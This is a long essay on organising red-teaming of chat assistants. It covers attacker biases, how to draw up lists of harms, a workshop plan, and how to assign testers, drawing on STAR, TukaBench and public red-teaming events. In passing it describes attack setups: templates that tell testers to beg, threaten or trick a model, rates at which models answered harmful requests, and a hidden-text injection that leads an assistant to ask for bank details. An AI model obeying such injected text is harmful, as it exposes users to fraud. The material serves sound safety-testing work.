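| Base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is) | Accounts that look like administrators' but have no special powers | Repeating what just worked and dropping what just failed |
| Confirmation bias | Altered commands that close the attacker's session | Persisting with a method that keeps failing |
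| Sunk-cost fallacy (continuing because of effort already spent) | A password-protected decoy | Persisting with a target no longer worth the effort |
| Loss aversion (weighing losses more than equal gains) | A note with passwords that are quick but risky to use | Preferring actions with a low risk of detection |

The bait distracted attackers. In the last two rounds, attackers who faced bait aimed 50% of their commands at the 13 machines on the route to the data, compared with 68% for attackers who faced none. But an unbiased attacker would also open a file that seems to contain passwords. Beltz and colleagues concede that their availability measure overestimates the bias, since accounts called "admin" often do have special powers. They also treated loss aversion inconsistently, counting both using the risky passwords and avoiding risk as biased.

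*Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers* (Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled design. Each of 33 attackers completed two one-hour sessions on a network where one server ran software far too old to belong there. In one session, that server also held about 20 decoy files. The median number of interactions with the old server rose from 40 to 104 with the decoys present, but attackers stole no fewer of the real target files.

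The attackers seem to have known that the old software was out of place. When 23 of them later estimated how many of 1,000 up-to-date Windows servers would run BusyBox, one of the old programs, half said 20 or fewer. Attacking out-of-place software may be sensible, because neglected software is often easy to break into. Similarly, a red-teamer who tests a rare harm may know how rare it is.

Questionnaire scores for base-rate neglect did not predict what Bhat and colleagues' attackers did. However, *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) reported a link between personality and tactics among 33 GAMBiT participants. Each standard deviation increase in self-reported willingness to take risks went with roughly three times as much use of two techniques, gaining entry and collecting data.

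However, the variance of the counts was 3.64 times what the statistical model assumed. Kim and colleagues say this made their tests more conservative, but it normally produces too many false positives. After the usual rough correction, which multiplies the standard errors by √3.64, or about 1.9, neither result for risk-taking would be statistically significant. The overall link between tactics and scores on a test of reflective thinking would still be significant.

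*Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Capture-the-Flag Cybersecurity Competitions* (2025) points out that small samples and after-the-fact analysis are common in this field. In one larger project, 111 experts worked on cybersecurity problems with classic bias tasks built in. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) report in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* that 81% of the biases known from earlier research appeared there too. Expertise is therefore a poor reason to assume that a red team is unbiased.

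These findings apply better to how people attack than to which harms they choose. The organisers of the network exercises set the goal, usually stealing data, and then observed how participants pursued it. A red-teamer who has spent six turns posing as a novelist might well keep going because of the effort already spent, but that does little to explain why she picked poisoning over debts. None of these studies asked people to rate a set of harms and then recorded which harm they tested.

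### A direct test

An experiment could fill that gap fairly cheaply. Participants would first name any subjects they refused to test. A random half would then read a short news story about a man who used a chatbot to plan a bombing, and the others would read a story of the same length unrelated to harm. Everyone would then rate several harms and choose one to test on a chatbot. All participants would get the same pay and the same neutral instructions, with no example topics.

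Each participant would make only one choice, so the choices would be independent, unlike fifty conversations by the same red-teamer. Someone who doesn't know which story each participant read would then sort the choices into categories. The main result would be the difference between the two groups in the share of participants who chose weapons or explosives.

If p₁ is that share without the bombing story, p₂ the share with it, and p̄ their average, the number of people needed in each group is:

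n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.842 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a rise from 20% to 30%, the formula gives 294 people per group, or 588 in all. Detecting a rise to only 25% would take about 1,094 per group.

The ratings would show whether the story also made bombings seem more common, more severe or more dreadful. They could not prove that dread caused the choice, because the experimenter assigns the stories at random but not the feelings. Having people rate every harm before they choose would also remind them of harms they might otherwise have forgotten, which could erase the effect of recall.

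A larger version could have half the participants choose first and rate afterwards. If the story affected only those who chose before seeing the list, recall would be the more likely explanation. If it affected both groups equally, feelings about the harm would be a better explanation, though some participants might have guessed what the experimenter wanted. Detecting a ten-point difference between the two versions would require about 2,200 participants.

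The study could also measure the effect of the instructions without adding to the original 588 participants. Half of each group would receive Anthropic's 2022 wording and half a plain request for harmful answers, so the effect of the wording could be compared directly with the effect of the news story. If the wording shifted choices by twenty percentage points and the story by two, an organiser should rewrite her instructions before worrying about what her team reads. She still could not rule out a larger effect from the story, because the margin of error with groups of this size is about seven points either way.

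## Drawing up a list of harms before testing starts

Careful instructions are of limited use if the list of harms behind them is incomplete. The organiser of the household exercise could ask more people what is missing from her draft, which leaves out debts and benefits, but experiments on incomplete lists suggest that they would miss most of the omissions.

### Noticing what is missing

A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment with a fault tree for a car that won't start. It had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered all other problems. One group of 93 students saw the full tree, while two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, each saw a version missing three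 of the six main branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students who noticed that branches were missing should have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". The table compares the share students put there with the share implied by the answers of people who saw the full tree. The last column shows how much of the missing branches' share was moved there.

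| Group and missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had | Part of the missing share that moved there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition and mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students; battery, fuel and engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition and mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The rest went to the branches that people could see. In the first group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

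The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, yet Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree. But only 16 mechanics saw the shortened tree, and even they gave most of the missing share to the wrong branches. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. A short list of harms might make an assistant look safer before anyone has tested it.

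Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People might be unable to think of the missing causes, which is a form of availability. They might think of a missing cause but assign it to a branch still shown in the tree, because the categories are ambiguous. Or they might trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Availability was a broad problem and ambiguity made it worse, but trust in the tree explained none of the effect.

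If that is right, telling colleagues that a draft may be incomplete won't help much, and neither will adding a row labelled "other". They already doubt that the draft is complete but still can't think of what is missing. The organiser would do better to have people write their own lists before they see hers. She can also reduce ambiguity by defining each category in one sentence. Without a definition, a colleague who thinks of wrong advice about benefits might assume that "fraud" covers it, since people often mention benefits and fraud together.

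### How splitting a category changes its weight

The way a list divides up harms also affects how much weight people give them. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event it describes. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the evidence for it that comes to mind. If H is one description and A is the alternative, then:

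judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s is support. Replacing a broad description with its parts is called unpacking. On this theory, unpacking H tends to raise s(H), because the parts remind people of cases they had forgotten or make them more prominent. Suppose "wrong advice about medicines" has a support of 10 and all other harms together have 40, so people give medicines 20%. The organiser then replaces that line with four: wrong doses, drug interactions, allergies, and advice during pregnancy. If the four have a combined support of 20, medicines now get 20/60, or 33%, although the assistant is no more dangerous than before.

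Doctors show the effect too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior hospital doctors. One group estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other group's list also named appendicitis and two infections. That group gave those three diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, and gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

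Another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues comes closer to red-teaming, because it concerned a decision about whether to run a test. They gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with a fever and a headache who took steroids for lupus. All the students got the same facts about the patient, but for half of them the description ended by saying that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". For the others, it also named four conditions more serious than sinusitis. In the first group, 20% would have ordered a head scan, compared with 32% in the second.

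Naming an example can also lower the probability people give a category. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that a cheerful eight-year-old hated some types of pet. The average answer was 56% when the question named no example, 57% when it named a typical one ("tarantulas or some other types of pets"), and 45% when it named an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). They suggest that people already have typical cases in mind when they read a broad category, so naming one adds little, while naming an untypical one makes the whole category seem less likely. Merely memorising the untypical example beforehand made no difference.

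These results are hard to reconcile with the original theory, under which unpacking cannot reduce support. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people add up support when they think about frequencies but average it when they think about resemblance. The organiser therefore needs to choose examples carefully, because if she illustrates wrong medical advice with a question about a parrot's eye drops, her colleagues may take the whole category less seriously.

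The number of lines on a list affects people's estimates. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports that estimates drift toward an equal share for each listed event, as if people started from equal shares and adjusted too little. A later replication of related work, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the effect but found that it depended on context more than expected. Suppose raters believe that medicines deserve 10% of the tests, but their answers fall halfway between that and an equal share. With five categories on the list, they will say 15%. If the organiser splits medicines into three lines, making seven in all, they will give those three lines about 26% in total.

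A detailed list helps people think of harms by reminding them of possibilities, but it causes problems when they also use it to set priorities. Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. The organiser could therefore collect harms in as much detail as she likes, then merge them into categories of roughly equal breadth before anyone rates them.

### Listing harms alone before discussing them

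Many teams would start with a brainstorming meeting. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared groups with the same number of people working separately. Researchers pooled the separate lists and removed the repeats. People working alone produced more ideas in 18 experiments, and there was no difference in the other four, which all used pairs.

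Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. In the first, 48 schoolboys in Germany had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. Groups of four produced an average of 24 ideas when they expected the researchers to assess them as a group, and 32 when they expected to be assessed individually. Four boys working alone produced a combined 65 and 84 under the same conditions. Their ideas were no better on average, but they had more good ones because they had more ideas.

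In the fourth experiment, which dealt with waiting, sixty psychology students suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some of them sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when somebody else was talking.

| How four people worked | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| Together, as an ordinary group | 55.7 |
| In separate rooms, waiting for a turn and hearing the others | 37.7 |
| In separate rooms, waiting for a turn but hearing nobody | 45.7 |
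| In separate rooms, ignoring the lights and speaking at any time | 102.7 |
| Alone, with no lights | 106.0 |

Having to wait roughly halved the number of ideas, even when there was nobody to listen to, though each figure is an average of only three sets of four people. The groups had time to spare, since talk filled only 73% of the session. Waiting seems to interrupt people's thinking. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of research, also identifies turn-taking as the major cause of the loss. A meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), also titled *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, found larger losses in bigger groups and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them down.

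People using a shared online document don't have to wait their turn, but they may not do better than people writing separate lists. *Electronic Brainstorming* reports only weak evidence that such tools beat working alone. Everyone would also see the first few entries, which could well influence the rest.

Fear of being judged can also reduce the number of ideas people produce. In Diehl and Stroebe's second experiment, students working alone produced about 46 ideas on average, but only about 26 when they believed that judges were listening or that classmates would later watch a recording. An employee might similarly leave out a harm that embarrasses her department if she knows her manager will read her list. In the third experiment, people did best when they worked alone and expected the researchers to compare their individual output, but had heard nothing about judges. That result comes from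 only two sets of four people. Still, it is a reason to tell each contributor that someone will count her entries but not grade them.

These experiments measured the number of ideas, not the range they covered. A contributor who lists ten ways to build a bomb has ten entries in one category. If nobody on the team has ever dealt with a benefits office, eight private lists could all omit harms involving one, and the team would need something to prompt it to consider them.

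### Imagined failures and cue lists

One kind of prompt asks people to imagine that the failure has already happened. In what the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem, a team assumes before a project starts that the project has failed, and each member writes down why. Klein overstated the evidence for this in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. He wrote that imagining an event as already past makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, and cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Participants in that study explained imaginary events, so nobody could check whether their explanations were correct. The results also suggested that the effect depends on treating the event as certain, not on placing it in the past.

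The organiser should ask people to imagine that the assistant has already hurt a customer and to describe what happened, rather than asking how it might hurt somebody. People told to imagine a disaster may go straight to the most dramatic one they know, so she could specify a modest loss, such as three months' income, and ask how the assistant caused it.

Cue lists direct attention to one type of hazard at a time. In construction, Alex Albert, Matthew Hallowell and colleagues taught crews to look for sources of energy, such as gravity, motion, electricity, pressure, heat and chemicals. They reasoned that an injury usually requires a release of energy. A worker asked about hazards in general may notice the saw in front of him but miss the loose pipe overhead. Thinking about gravity may help him see it. In field trials, crews named a larger share of the hazards around them after learning the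 cues.

A list of hazards is easier to check in construction than for a chat assistant, because researchers can inspect the site and compare a crew's list with the hazards there. The construction cues are also based on physics, so they cover nearly every way of getting hurt on a building site. Harms from a chat assistant have no common ingredient like energy, so a cue list for them will be less complete. People may also trust that list too much, for the same reason they trusted the shortened fault trees.

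### What people name when the subject is AI

Two recent surveys tested scenarios as a way to get people to name AI risks. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the US, 93% of whom used generative AI. Participants first gave their general opinion of the technology. Each then read one of 24 short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, many of them based on reported incidents. Half the participants read only what the user wanted, such as a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and said what could go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong (the recipe included a cereal containing nuts) and described a possible consequence.

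When they explained their general opinions of AI's impact, 43% of participants mentioned only benefits. The others mostly named broad social problems, such as job losses (13%), damage to the environment (12%) and a decline in creativity or critical thinking (10%). People gave more varied and specific answers about the scenarios, including injury, financial loss and trouble at work or school. These answers depended more on the situation than on the AI's fault. Two scenarios illustrated the same failure of common sense, but people who read about a recipe worried about injury, while those who read about a trivia quiz worried about false beliefs and wasted time. Within a scenario, people tended to name the same risks whether or not they knew what had gone wrong.

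This is encouraging but doesn't prove that scenarios work better than a direct question. The opening questions asked for opinions, not a list of risks, and some of the variety must come from using 24 different situations. In a fairer test, researchers would randomly assign people to two groups, asking one to list everything that could go wrong with a chatbot and giving the other scenarios for the same length of time.

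The scenarios also left gaps. Of the people who had to work out for themselves what could go wrong, 28% mentioned poor-quality output and 27% mentioned false information. Few mentioned malicious use, problems with how companies collect and use data, or uses the developer had not foreseen. Li and colleagues think people notice the failures they run into when they use AI themselves. They also acknowledge that most scenarios cast the participant as the user, which may have discouraged people from imagining a malicious user.

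Anthropic's crowdworkers left almost the opposite gaps. Their job was to attack a model, and they seldom asked it for advice. Li and colleagues' participants, who were told to imagine using a chatbot, thought of bad advice but seldom of crime. Each group apparently thought of the harms that suited its assigned role. An organiser can make use of this by having the same people take both roles.

The failures participants named most often were not the ones they rated most likely. When Li and colleagues described cases of people misusing the chatbot, such as students who let it write their essays, participants tended to find them very plausible. Counting how often people mention a harm is therefore a poor substitute for asking them how likely it is.

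People's ratings of a risk can depend on whether the risk is named. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked 139 students, most of them in computer science or data science, to rate their concern about 12 named risks, such as bias and privacy. The students also rated ten scenarios of AI use, such as a platform that ranks job applicants, which were meant to involve those risks without naming them. They were considerably more concerned about the named risks. Students who specialised in AI showed more concern about the named risks than other students did, but saw less risk in the scenarios.

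The comparison isn't exact, because a student rating the job platform was judging the whole product and may have considered its benefits as well as bias. But it is still a reason to name harms explicitly when people rate them, to keep scenarios for the earlier stage when people are trying to think of harms, and not to leave those scenarios to the AI specialists.

### A plan for the session

The plan below takes two hours and twenty minutes and suits about eight people. The group should include several people who don't work on the product. Beforehand, the organiser writes 16 short descriptions of somebody using the assistant, in which nothing goes wrong. She keeps her own draft list of harms out of sight until the grouping stage.

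| Step | Minutes | What people do | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blank page | 10 | Each person silently lists harms the assistant could cause | Brainstorming experiments on social problems |
| 2. Scenarios | 20 | Each person reads four scenarios and writes what could go wrong, first as the user and then as somebody with bad intentions | The survey by Li and colleagues, on AI; the change of role is an untested addition to it |
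| 3. Imagined failure | 10 | Each person explains how the assistant cost a customer three months' income, then how it injured somebody | Studies of how people explain imaginary events |
| 4. Cue cards | 15 | Each person writes a harm to fit each of five cards | Hazard recognition in construction |
| 5. Break | 20 | The organiser pools the lists and removes exact repeats and names | Practical convenience |
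| 6. Discussion | 30 | The group clarifies entries and adds new ones, but deletes nothing | Brainstorming experiments, which support putting it after the private lists |
| 7. Grouping | 20 | The group compares its entries with the organiser's draft, then forms and defines categories of similar breadth | Fault trees and medical diagnosis |
| 8. Rating | 15 | Each person privately rates the categories | Medical diagnosis and probability judgement, plus the student survey on AI |

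Ten minutes is probably enough for the first step, the blank page. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, the groups had produced more than 90% of their ideas after 10 to 12 minutes, and people working alone reached that point sooner. Any extra time is better used on new prompts.

The cue cards for step 4 come from a sheet with four questions. This version is for the household assistant:

| Question | Possible answers | A harm it might bring to mind |
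|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | The user; someone in the user's care; a stranger; many people at once | A child receives an adult's dose of a medicine |
| How fast? | At once; within weeks; over years | A user gradually stops seeing friends and talks only to the assistant |
| By whose intent? | Nobody's; the user's; an outsider's; the company's | A scammer's letter contains hidden text that makes the assistant ask for bank details |
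| In what setting? | At home; at work; with a bank, landlord or public office; in a use the company never planned | A landlord uses the assistant to decide which tenants to evict |

The answers make 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 192 combinations, too many to work through in 15 minutes. Each card therefore has one randomly chosen answer to each question, and eight people with five cards each cover up to 40 combinations. One card might read "someone in the user's care; within weeks; nobody's intent; with a public office". A person holding it could think of a man who fills in the wrong form on the assistant's advice and loses his mother's disability payments. Some combinations will make no sense, and people can skip those.

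The two answers about the company are there because participants in Li and colleagues' study seldom thought of data collection or unforeseen uses. The sheet will also leave out some harms, so the cards come after the blank page. Someone who saw the four questions first might spend the whole session answering them and never write down a harm that fits none of them.

In the discussion, the organiser should ask for each harm as a full sentence that names the person affected, what the assistant does and what happens next. "The assistant gives a tenant the wrong deadline, and she loses her right to appeal" gives a red-teamer a rough idea of what to try, whereas "bad legal advice" is hard to test. The organiser can later break the sentence into the parts that parameterised instructions need. Some entries will describe real harms that no conversation with the assistant could reveal, such as the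 company selling its records. The organiser should pass those to whoever is responsible for them rather than drop them.

She can check whether the layout of the list influences the ratings by showing medicines as a single line to half the raters and splitting them into four lines for the other half, then adding up the four scores. If the first half gives medicines 15% of the tests and the second half gives them 30%, the layout may well be responsible, and neither figure is very reliable. But with only four people in each half, one unusual rater could produce the same gap. Rating takes only minutes, so she could send both versions to a few dozen more people after the session.

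She can also find out which steps were worth the time. If people mark each entry with the step that produced it, she can count the new categories from each step. Later steps will tend to add fewer because people have already written down the easy harms, so in a second session half the group should do the cue cards before the imagined failures. If the cards produce almost nothing in either position, she can drop them. She should also keep the original private lists, because the overlap between them helps her estimate how much the combined list still lacks.

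## Choosing testers and assigning harms to them

Once the list of harms is ready, the organiser has to decide who will do the testing and how much freedom each tester has to choose which harms to test. The two decisions depend on each other. A man who has fought a benefits office over a missed deadline knows things that a software engineer may not, but that knowledge doesn't help if the organiser assigns him to test whether a model will explain how to build a pipe bomb. Letting testers choose adds little if they would all choose the same harms.

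### How STAR assigned its attacks

Google DeepMind's STAR exercise relied heavily on assignment. Weidinger and colleagues had 225 red-teamers hold 8,360 conversations with a company's chat model. They used parameterised instructions, meaning that a program filled in a template afresh for each conversation. The template had up to five parts:

1. a rule from the company's content policy, which the red-teamer had to try to make the model break
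2. how aggressively to try (low, medium or high)
3. a use to imitate, such as looking up information or entertainment
4. a topic, which the red-teamer picked but had to settle on before starting
5. for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target

The program chose the other values at random. One set of instructions told the red-teamer to get the model to promote something that could kill or disable a person, to beg, threaten or trick it if necessary, and to pose as someone trying to understand a subject. She still had to think of the topic, though she could ask for a random suggestion.

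The red-teamers earned an hourly wage, so unlike Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022, they gained nothing by rushing or reusing a template. They spent 1,614 hours on the attacks. Conversations averaged about 16 turns and took just under 12 minutes each. At that pace, the household team's 1,000 conversations would take about 193 hours, or nearly ten hours for each of the team's twenty red-teamers.

The design also tested whether people are better at attacking a model on subjects that affect them. Members of a demographic group made half of the attacks aimed at that group, and outsiders made the other half. Weidinger and colleagues expected members to know more of the insults and stereotypes that a real bigot would use.

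Matching made no significant difference to success. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29% (p = 0.30). When breaking any rule counted as success, the rates were 41% for members and 35% for outsiders (p = 0.10). Judging by the p-values, outsiders could still be up to about nine percentage points better at breaking the assigned rule, or members up to about three points better. Members could be up to 13 points better at breaking any rule.

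Testers' success rates also don't measure their blind spots. Members and outsiders could succeed equally often with different attacks, and a team with both would then find more faults than a team with only one. Weidinger and colleagues did not compare the variety of the two groups' attacks, so it is not known whether this happens.

### What assignment improved

The assigned tasks spread the attacks fairly evenly across the groups the researchers had chosen. The exceptions were non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the researchers could not recruit enough red-teamers and annotators from those groups. All the participants lived in the US, and 56% were women.

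Because the program had mixed the parameters at random, the researchers could also look for patterns afterwards without collecting more data, and they found a fault that a looser exercise could easily have missed. The model was not significantly more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped remarks about one race than another, or about one gender than another. But it did worse on some combinations of race and gender than the separate results would predict (p = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes). Further exploration pointed to some groups of non-white women.

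The evidence that assigning harms to testers widens coverage is weaker. Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR with older datasets that differed from it in the model, the pay and much else, and they acknowledge that they ran no controlled comparison with open-ended instructions. They fairly point out that the older exercises gave people more freedom and still produced clusters of similar attacks. But STAR's attacks also clustered, around the subjects named in its instructions.

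A random generator assigns harms to red-teamers, but a person has to write the list it draws from. STAR's rules came from a policy with three headings: dangerous or illegal activity, misinformation, and sexually explicit content. The researchers focused on two of the rules, those on hate speech and stereotypes. They assigned attacks by race and gender but not by religion, age or disability, partly because more combinations would have overloaded the red-teamers and left too few conversations for each one.

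Assignment therefore moves the choice of harms, and any bias in it, from the red-teamers to whoever sets the parameters. If the household organiser dreads explosives and gives them 30% of the assignments, twenty sensible people will follow her preference. If she forgets debts, nobody will test them, not even the man who could have told her about appeal deadlines. This may be worse than letting the twenty choose for themselves, because some of them would have covered harms that others missed.

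On the other hand, the organiser's choices are now easy to inspect, because the parameters are in a file and a colleague can compare them with the reference distribution before anybody starts work. When testers choose their own harms, the organiser learns the mix of harms only after paying for the work.

### What red-teamers' experience adds

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that local knowledge exposes faults. The researchers started with JailbreakBench, a widely used set of 100 harmful requests in English, and had two native speakers of African languages rewrite the requests for African settings. For example, a request for a guide to cheating in online exams became a question about the tactics schools use to cheat in two of Uganda's national exams.

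Separately, people based in Nigeria wrote 343 requests on subjects that JailbreakBench lacks, such as local government and regional conflicts. One request was about how to forge results from two West African examination bodies. The researchers did not show these writers JailbreakBench, so that they would not imitate it. Translators later adapted all the requests into seven African languages, but the English versions give the cleanest comparison because only the content differs. The table gives the share of English requests that drew a harmful answer.

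| Model | Original requests | Rewritten for African settings | Written by people in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.8% |
| Grok-4.3 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 22.2% |
| Average of nine models | 5.8% | 17.0% | 22.5% |

All nine models did worse on the rewritten requests than on the originals, and worse again on the new ones. The last column overstates the difference, because Akinode and colleagues threw out new requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused. They describe no such filter for the rewritten requests, so the middle column is better evidence. But rewriting may have changed more than the setting. A model could answer the question about Ugandan schools with something like a newspaper report, whereas the original request plainly asks for a guide to cheating.

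The pattern is harder to interpret in the African languages, because a low rate of harmful answers often meant that the model had misunderstood the requests. Averaged over six of those languages, models gave off-target answers to 20% of harmful requests, compared with 6% in English.

Akinode and colleagues sorted all 343 new requests into JailbreakBench's ten categories. A coverage table would list the same ten categories before and after, so it would not show any improvement. The writers in Nigeria had widened coverage within the categories, which a quota for fraud or privacy would not have done by itself. The household organiser has the same problem on a smaller scale. She can assign debts and benefits to anyone, but someone who has never claimed a benefit may ask only the questions that a well-informed official would ask.

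Professional knowledge probably works in a similar way. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, mention an earlier healthcare exercise in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. Tight instructions could waste such knowledge, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest giving specialists the parameters as optional starting points. A pharmacist given "medicines, no bad intent, looking up information" might know to ask about grapefruit rather than aspirin.

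### Opening the test to the public

Another way to get varied experience is to let anyone take part. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe three such exercises held in late 2024. They were responding to complaints that in-house teams are too alike and too attached to the developer's own categories of harm.

The first exercise, a pilot for the US standards agency NIST, enrolled 457 people, who only had to be at least 18 and live in the US. The second, at a security conference, drew its red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the first. The third, which Singapore's government helped to run, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and nine languages.

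Enrolment in the NIST pilot was open, but the 457 participants had no say in which harms they tested for. They had to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, make a travel adviser get facts or itineraries wrong, or make a film guide reveal spoilers. They could use all their experience in deciding how to do this, but someone who knew that chatbots mishandle tenancy law had nowhere to report it.

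Choosing the top scorers for a second round also has a drawback, because the people who broke the first-round systems most often may not be those with the most unusual ideas. Kennedy and colleagues describe the finalists as a varied group, but their overview does not compare the public's findings with those of an in-house team on the same systems.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and visits to three public events. They found that these events teach people how models fail, but that organisers invite the public to judge only systems that already exist. If a visitor points out a missing category of harm, the company learns of it when changing the product is most expensive.

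### The cost of attacking stereotypes about oneself

Recruiting people because a harm affects them means asking them to spend hours trying to make a model produce it. Kim and colleagues studied how this affected 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea. Many Koreans look down on such people for not going to a university in Seoul. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to disparage people like them.

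Participants' experience shaped their attacks. One private tutor had heard that parents in one area hired only graduates of prestigious universities. He asked the model to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university, sees him out, and then calls a friend to talk about the tutor. Others used scenarios involving blind dates, job interviews and meals with relatives. Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful.

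The participants filled in questionnaires before and after the task. The last column of this table is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so 1 is a large effect.

| Measure | Direction of change | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Up | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Up | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Up | 0.71 |
| Regard for one's group | Down | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |
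| Positive feelings | No significant change | – |

Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept what the model wrote about regional graduates. Some participants took the output as society's opinion, because the model had learned from so many people. One man whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having tried so hard to make a chatbot agree that he was inferior.

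Most participants nevertheless said the experience was worthwhile and were willing to do it again, and 14 wanted more time. Several took pride in protecting other people from the same treatment. Excluding people from this work for their own good would therefore be patronising, but an organiser cannot treat their willingness as proof that the work did them no harm.

The study has no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of attacking one's own group from the effect of reading 45 minutes of abuse about anybody. Kim and colleagues also did not follow up with participants to see how long the distress lasted. The changes occurred even though the researchers warned applicants about the content, screened out seven who showed signs of trauma, promised full pay to anyone who stopped early, had someone with counselling training watch for distress, and ended with a rest and a debriefing. They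 did not test which of these precautions helped.

The screening was right, but it removed people who may have known the harm best. An organiser can keep some of their knowledge by asking them to describe a situation in writing and having somebody else carry out the attack. The organiser would probably still lose some of it, since one participant said his follow-up questions came from knowing how such remarks feel. But in STAR, outsiders broke the assigned rule about as often as members did, so organisers have little reason to insist that people attack stereotypes about themselves.

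Kim and colleagues also suggest treating safe answers as achievements, since their participants could succeed only by getting the model to insult them. Paying testers by the hour also helps, because their pay then doesn't depend on getting harmful answers.

### Free choice, quotas and bonuses

Testers who choose their own harms can cover ones that nobody put on the list, but they can also repeat whatever is easiest. In *Beat the Machine*, an early experiment with a simpler kind of AI, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid crowdworkers to find web pages that a hate-speech classifier got wrong. The researchers mainly wanted hateful pages that the classifier had passed as harmless, which were rare. The workers mostly sent harmless pages that it had flagged as hateful, because those were much easier to find, and some sent random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong.

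Attenberg and colleagues fixed this by splitting the task in two, so workers looking for missed hate speech could no longer submit the easier kind of error. A quota for each harm category works similarly.

A restriction can also help testers think. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) had crowdworkers look for mistakes by three text classifiers. Some workers got a rule that approximated how the classifier decided. For example, if the rule was that a film review containing "best" and not "bad" is positive, they had to write a negative review that still fit the rule. These workers found errors much more efficiently than workers without a rule on two of the three datasets. On the third, the rules described the classifier poorly and gave no such advantage. Assigning testers a target seems to work when the person who wrote the instructions has a good idea of where the faults are.

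Vandenhof and Law also compared a program that learned which rules were most productive with one that picked rules at random. They found no large difference, so an organiser without the learning program may lose little.

Bonuses leave testers free to choose what to look for but change which finds pay best. In the final version of their system, Attenberg and colleagues paid one cent for the basic task and up to 50 cents for each error, with the largest bonuses for errors that the classifier had made with high confidence. The classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages that workers submitted for hate speech and 25% of those for adult content, compared with 9% and 16% of pages in a random sample that staff checked, stratified by the classifier's confidence. For a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier's confidence had been at its maximum.

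That comparison shows the value of sending people to look for errors, but it does not isolate the effect of the bonus, because no group did the same search for flat pay. The bonus also rewarded errors the classifier made with high confidence, whether or not they were new, so a worker who found one kind of page that reliably fooled it could keep submitting similar pages. A chat assistant usually gives no confidence score, so the household organiser would need a different rule, such as a bonus for the first failure of each kind, which none of these studies tested.

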